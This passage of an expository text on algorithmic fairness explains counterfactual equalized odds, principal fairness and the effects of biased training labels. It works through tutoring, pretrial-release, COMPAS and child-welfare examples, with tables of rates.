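Coston and colleagues propose a general form of this repair. Let Y(0) be the outcome that would follow if the decision-maker did not intervene. *Counterfactual equalized odds* requires D to be independent of A given Y(0). The corresponding version of equal opportunity requires this independence only among people whose Y(0) gives them a claim to the favourable decision. A lender would instead use the outcome under approval on standard terms, since that is when repayment can be observed.

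"Counterfactual" here refers to changing the decision, whereas in counterfactual fairness it refers to changing the person's group. *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning* (Rahmattalabi and Xiang, 2022) defines a "causal equalized odds" that also changes the group, as the decision-maker perceives it. Coston and colleagues think that changing the group is a poor way to decide who needs help. A girl who is likely to fail an exam because of sex discrimination might have passed it if she were a boy, but she still needs a tutor.

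*Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments* (Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) uses a tutoring example to show how much the two versions of equalized odds can differ. Students have a claim to a tutor if they would fail without one. In the past, 60% of such students in the minority group and 40% in the majority group had a tutor. A new tool flags 80% of the students who failed and 10% of those who passed, in both groups, so it satisfies ordinary equalized odds.

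Suppose tutoring always works. Of the minority students who needed help, 60% had a tutor and passed, and the tool flags 10% of such students. The other 40% had no tutor and failed, and the tool flags 80% of those. It therefore flags 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 80% = 38% of the minority students who need a tutor, compared with 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 80% = 52% in the majority. If the school gave tutors only to flagged students, the share of minority students who get a tutor when they need one would fall from 60% to 38%.

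Nobody observes Y(0) for people who received the intervention, so estimating these rates requires three assumptions:

1. **Consistency.** The recorded outcome is the one that follows from the decision the person received, and decisions about other people do not affect it.
2. **No hidden common causes.** Among people with the same recorded features, the past decision is unrelated to Y(0).
3. **Positivity.** Every kind of person had some chance of receiving no intervention.

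The second assumption can't be tested. Given all three, the analyst fits one model of the chance of a bad outcome without intervention, μ(X), and another of the chance of intervention, π(X). Each person's estimated outcome starts at μ(X). For people who received no intervention, the analyst adds the first model's error divided by the chance of no intervention, (Y − μ(X)) ÷ (1 − π(X)). The division gives more weight to people who resemble those who did receive it. To estimate the share of people with a bad Y(0) whom the tool flags, the analyst divides the sum of these estimates over the flagged people by the sum over everyone. The result is reliable in large samples if either model is correct.

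Coston and colleagues prove that ordinary equalized odds implies the counterfactual version only under a balance condition, which there is no particular reason to expect. One set of assumptions that guarantees this condition includes that the tool's output is independent of group, which means the tool already satisfies demographic parity.

They also tested a standard correction for equalized odds on simulated data. In these data, treatment greatly reduced the risk of a bad outcome, and 71% of one group had received it, compared with 40% of the other. Before the correction, people who would have had a bad outcome without treatment had an average risk score of 0.50 in both groups. The correction equalised the average scores of people with a *recorded* bad outcome, but it lowered the average for people who would have had a bad outcome without treatment to 0.42 in the more-treated group and 0.36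 in the less-treated group. People in the less-treated group would then also be less likely to get treatment in future.

The real data came from more than 30,000 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. An investigation can prevent harm, so a model trained on recorded outcomes underestimates the risk in the kinds of cases that staff used to investigate. If half of all calls were investigated, such a model would have screened out nearly 50% of the cases in which a child was later placed outside the home, compared with 27% for a model that predicted the risk without an investigation.

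Mishler and colleagues adapted the 2016 repair to the counterfactual criterion and applied it to COMPAS scores for 5,278 defendants. They estimated that COMPAS gave low-risk ratings to 57% of the Black defendants and 76% of the white defendants who would not have reoffended if released. After the repair, the rates were 61% and 58%. The gap narrowed mostly because the rate for white defendants fell. The method re-rated 23% of low-risk white defendants as high risk and 9% of high-risk Black defendants as low risk. They present this as an illustration of the method. Because the data do not record who was released before trial, they treated everyone who left jail within three days as released.

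### Principal fairness

Two people with the same Y(0) can still differ in how a decision would affect them. Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, therefore group people by their potential outcomes under both possible decisions. *Principal fairness* requires the decision to be independent of A within each of these groups, called principal strata. In their example, a judge decides whether to release or detain arrested people.

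| Stratum | Released in Group 1 | Released in Group 2 | Release rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: no new crime either way | 120 of 150 | 160 of 200 | 80% |
| Preventable: new crime only if released | 70 of 140 | 80 of 160 | 50% |
| Backlash: new crime only if detained | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50% |
| Dangerous: new crime either way | 30 of 150 | 20 of 100 | 20% |

The judge satisfies principal fairness but not counterfactual equalized odds. Among people who would commit a crime if released, the judge detains 190 of 290 in Group 1 (66%) and 160 of 260 in Group 2 (62%), because a larger share of those in Group 1 are dangerous rather than preventable. The judge also fails ordinary equalized odds but happens to satisfy ordinary equal opportunity, releasing 60% of the people in each group who commit no new crime.

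The extra detail matters only if the outcome after the intervention varies in a way related to the group. If nobody could commit a crime in detention, the dangerous and backlash strata would be empty, and principal fairness would be equivalent to counterfactual equalized odds.

Principal fairness is harder to estimate, because nobody is both released and detained. Imai and Jiang assume that there are no hidden common causes and that detention never causes a crime that release would have prevented (monotonicity). The second assumption rules out the backlash stratum, which their table includes, so their method could not recover the strata in that table. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) applies the criterion to a pretrial experiment to test whether showing judges a risk assessment reduces the differences between groups within each stratum.

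Replacing the recorded outcome with potential outcomes does not make the causal reading correct. In another example from Imai and Jiang, each person has a score between 0 and 1 that is unrelated to their stratum but tends to be higher in one group. A rule with a threshold of 0.8 for that group and 0.4 for the other selects 36% of each group in every stratum, so it satisfies principal fairness even though it uses the group directly. A rule with a threshold of 0.4 for everyone has no arrow from group to decision, but it violates principal fairness because it selects 84% of the higher-scoring group and 36% of the other.

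### Training on biased records

Researchers can measure the damage from label bias by adding errors to a dataset on purpose. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues changed some positive training labels in the disadvantaged group to negative, trained ordinary models, and tested them on unaltered data. The table shows the gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, for four of their datasets. The second column shows how well the features predict the group, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

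| Dataset | Predictability of group | No labels changed | 20% changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, by sex) | 0.93 | 8 | 21 | 55 |
| NIH (chest X-rays, by sex) | 1.00 | 1 | 9 | 48 |
| Folktables (employment, by ethnicity) | 0.68 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| COMPAS (reoffending, by ethnicity) | 0.69 | 17 | 21 | 15 |

A model can learn to predict too few positives for one group alone if the features reveal who belongs to it. Otherwise, it predicts too few for both groups, which keeps the gap in true positive rates small but lowers the rate for everyone. The unaltered test data may also contain label bias, since the COMPAS labels depend on arrests.

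These models had no fairness constraint, so the experiment does not test whether enforcing a criterion would undo the damage. Favier and colleagues study that question for demographic parity. They imagine a fair world where both groups have the same base rate, and a biased process that produces the data. If the process changes only labels, the features stay the same, so a model's approval gap is the same in the biased data as in the fair world. Reducing the gap to zero then brings the model closer to the fair one. If the process removes people depending on their group and outcome, enforcing parity overshoots, as in the earlier example with half of Group 2's repayers missing.

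The experiments largely agree with this theory. Favier and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Wick and others, who added label bias and selection bias to simulated data. Under label bias, models trained towards parity were more accurate on fair data than an unconstrained model. Under selection bias, the models trained towards parity went wrong unless parity was measured on a separate, unbiased sample. In Favier and colleagues' own simulations, a method that trains a model against an adversary did best under label bias but poorly under selection bias. A method that reweights the training data should have handled selection bias well but did not, and Favier and colleagues could not fully explain why.

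Ceccon and colleagues removed people from Y = 1 at random. By the arithmetic of the arrest example, this leaves the measured true positive rate correct, so enforcing equal opportunity on the biased labels should also equalise that rate on the original labels. Enforcement would not do this if the errors had added people to Y = 1.

Results on face photographs are less encouraging. In *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025), an ordinary classifier's error-rate gap rose from 8.8 to 29.1 points when label bias increased from 0.2 to 0.4. At the higher level, four existing alternatives to ordinary training made little difference, with gaps between 28.6 and 30.3 points.

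### Choosing a better outcome

Defenders of equal opportunity can reply that the records are at fault and that a decision-maker should choose the outcome more carefully. This reply works when a better measure exists. A health-care algorithm can predict illness instead of cost. A lender can approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject, on the same terms for everyone, to learn how many of them repay. Some will default, but this approach addresses both selective labels and the effect of loan terms.

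Ceccon and colleagues consider equal opportunity especially important in fields such as health care, where reasonably accurate outcomes are available and a missed diagnosis does serious harm. They see a larger role for demographic parity in employment, credit and criminal justice, where reliable outcomes are harder to obtain. But even medical records need checking, because illness more often goes unrecorded in groups with poor access to care.

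Changing the predicted outcome can fix missing data but leave bias in how the outcome is recorded. Earlier work on child-welfare hotlines predicted whether a child would be placed outside the home, which is known only for investigated families. Coston and colleagues instead predicted whether someone would call the hotline about the child again within six months, which can be observed without an investigation. But a second call depends on someone deciding to report the family. If people report families of one race more readily, group membership affects the new record too.

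Better measurement also cannot settle what should count as a good outcome. Mitchell and colleagues observe that even a perfect record of crime would reflect how a society defines crime. Better measurement does not answer Oneto and Chiappa's objection to the perfect classifier either. If discrimination at work has lowered a group's income and made its members less able to repay, the records of their defaults are still accurate. Equal opportunity then protects only those who would repay anyway, so it requires nothing for those who would default because of the discrimination.
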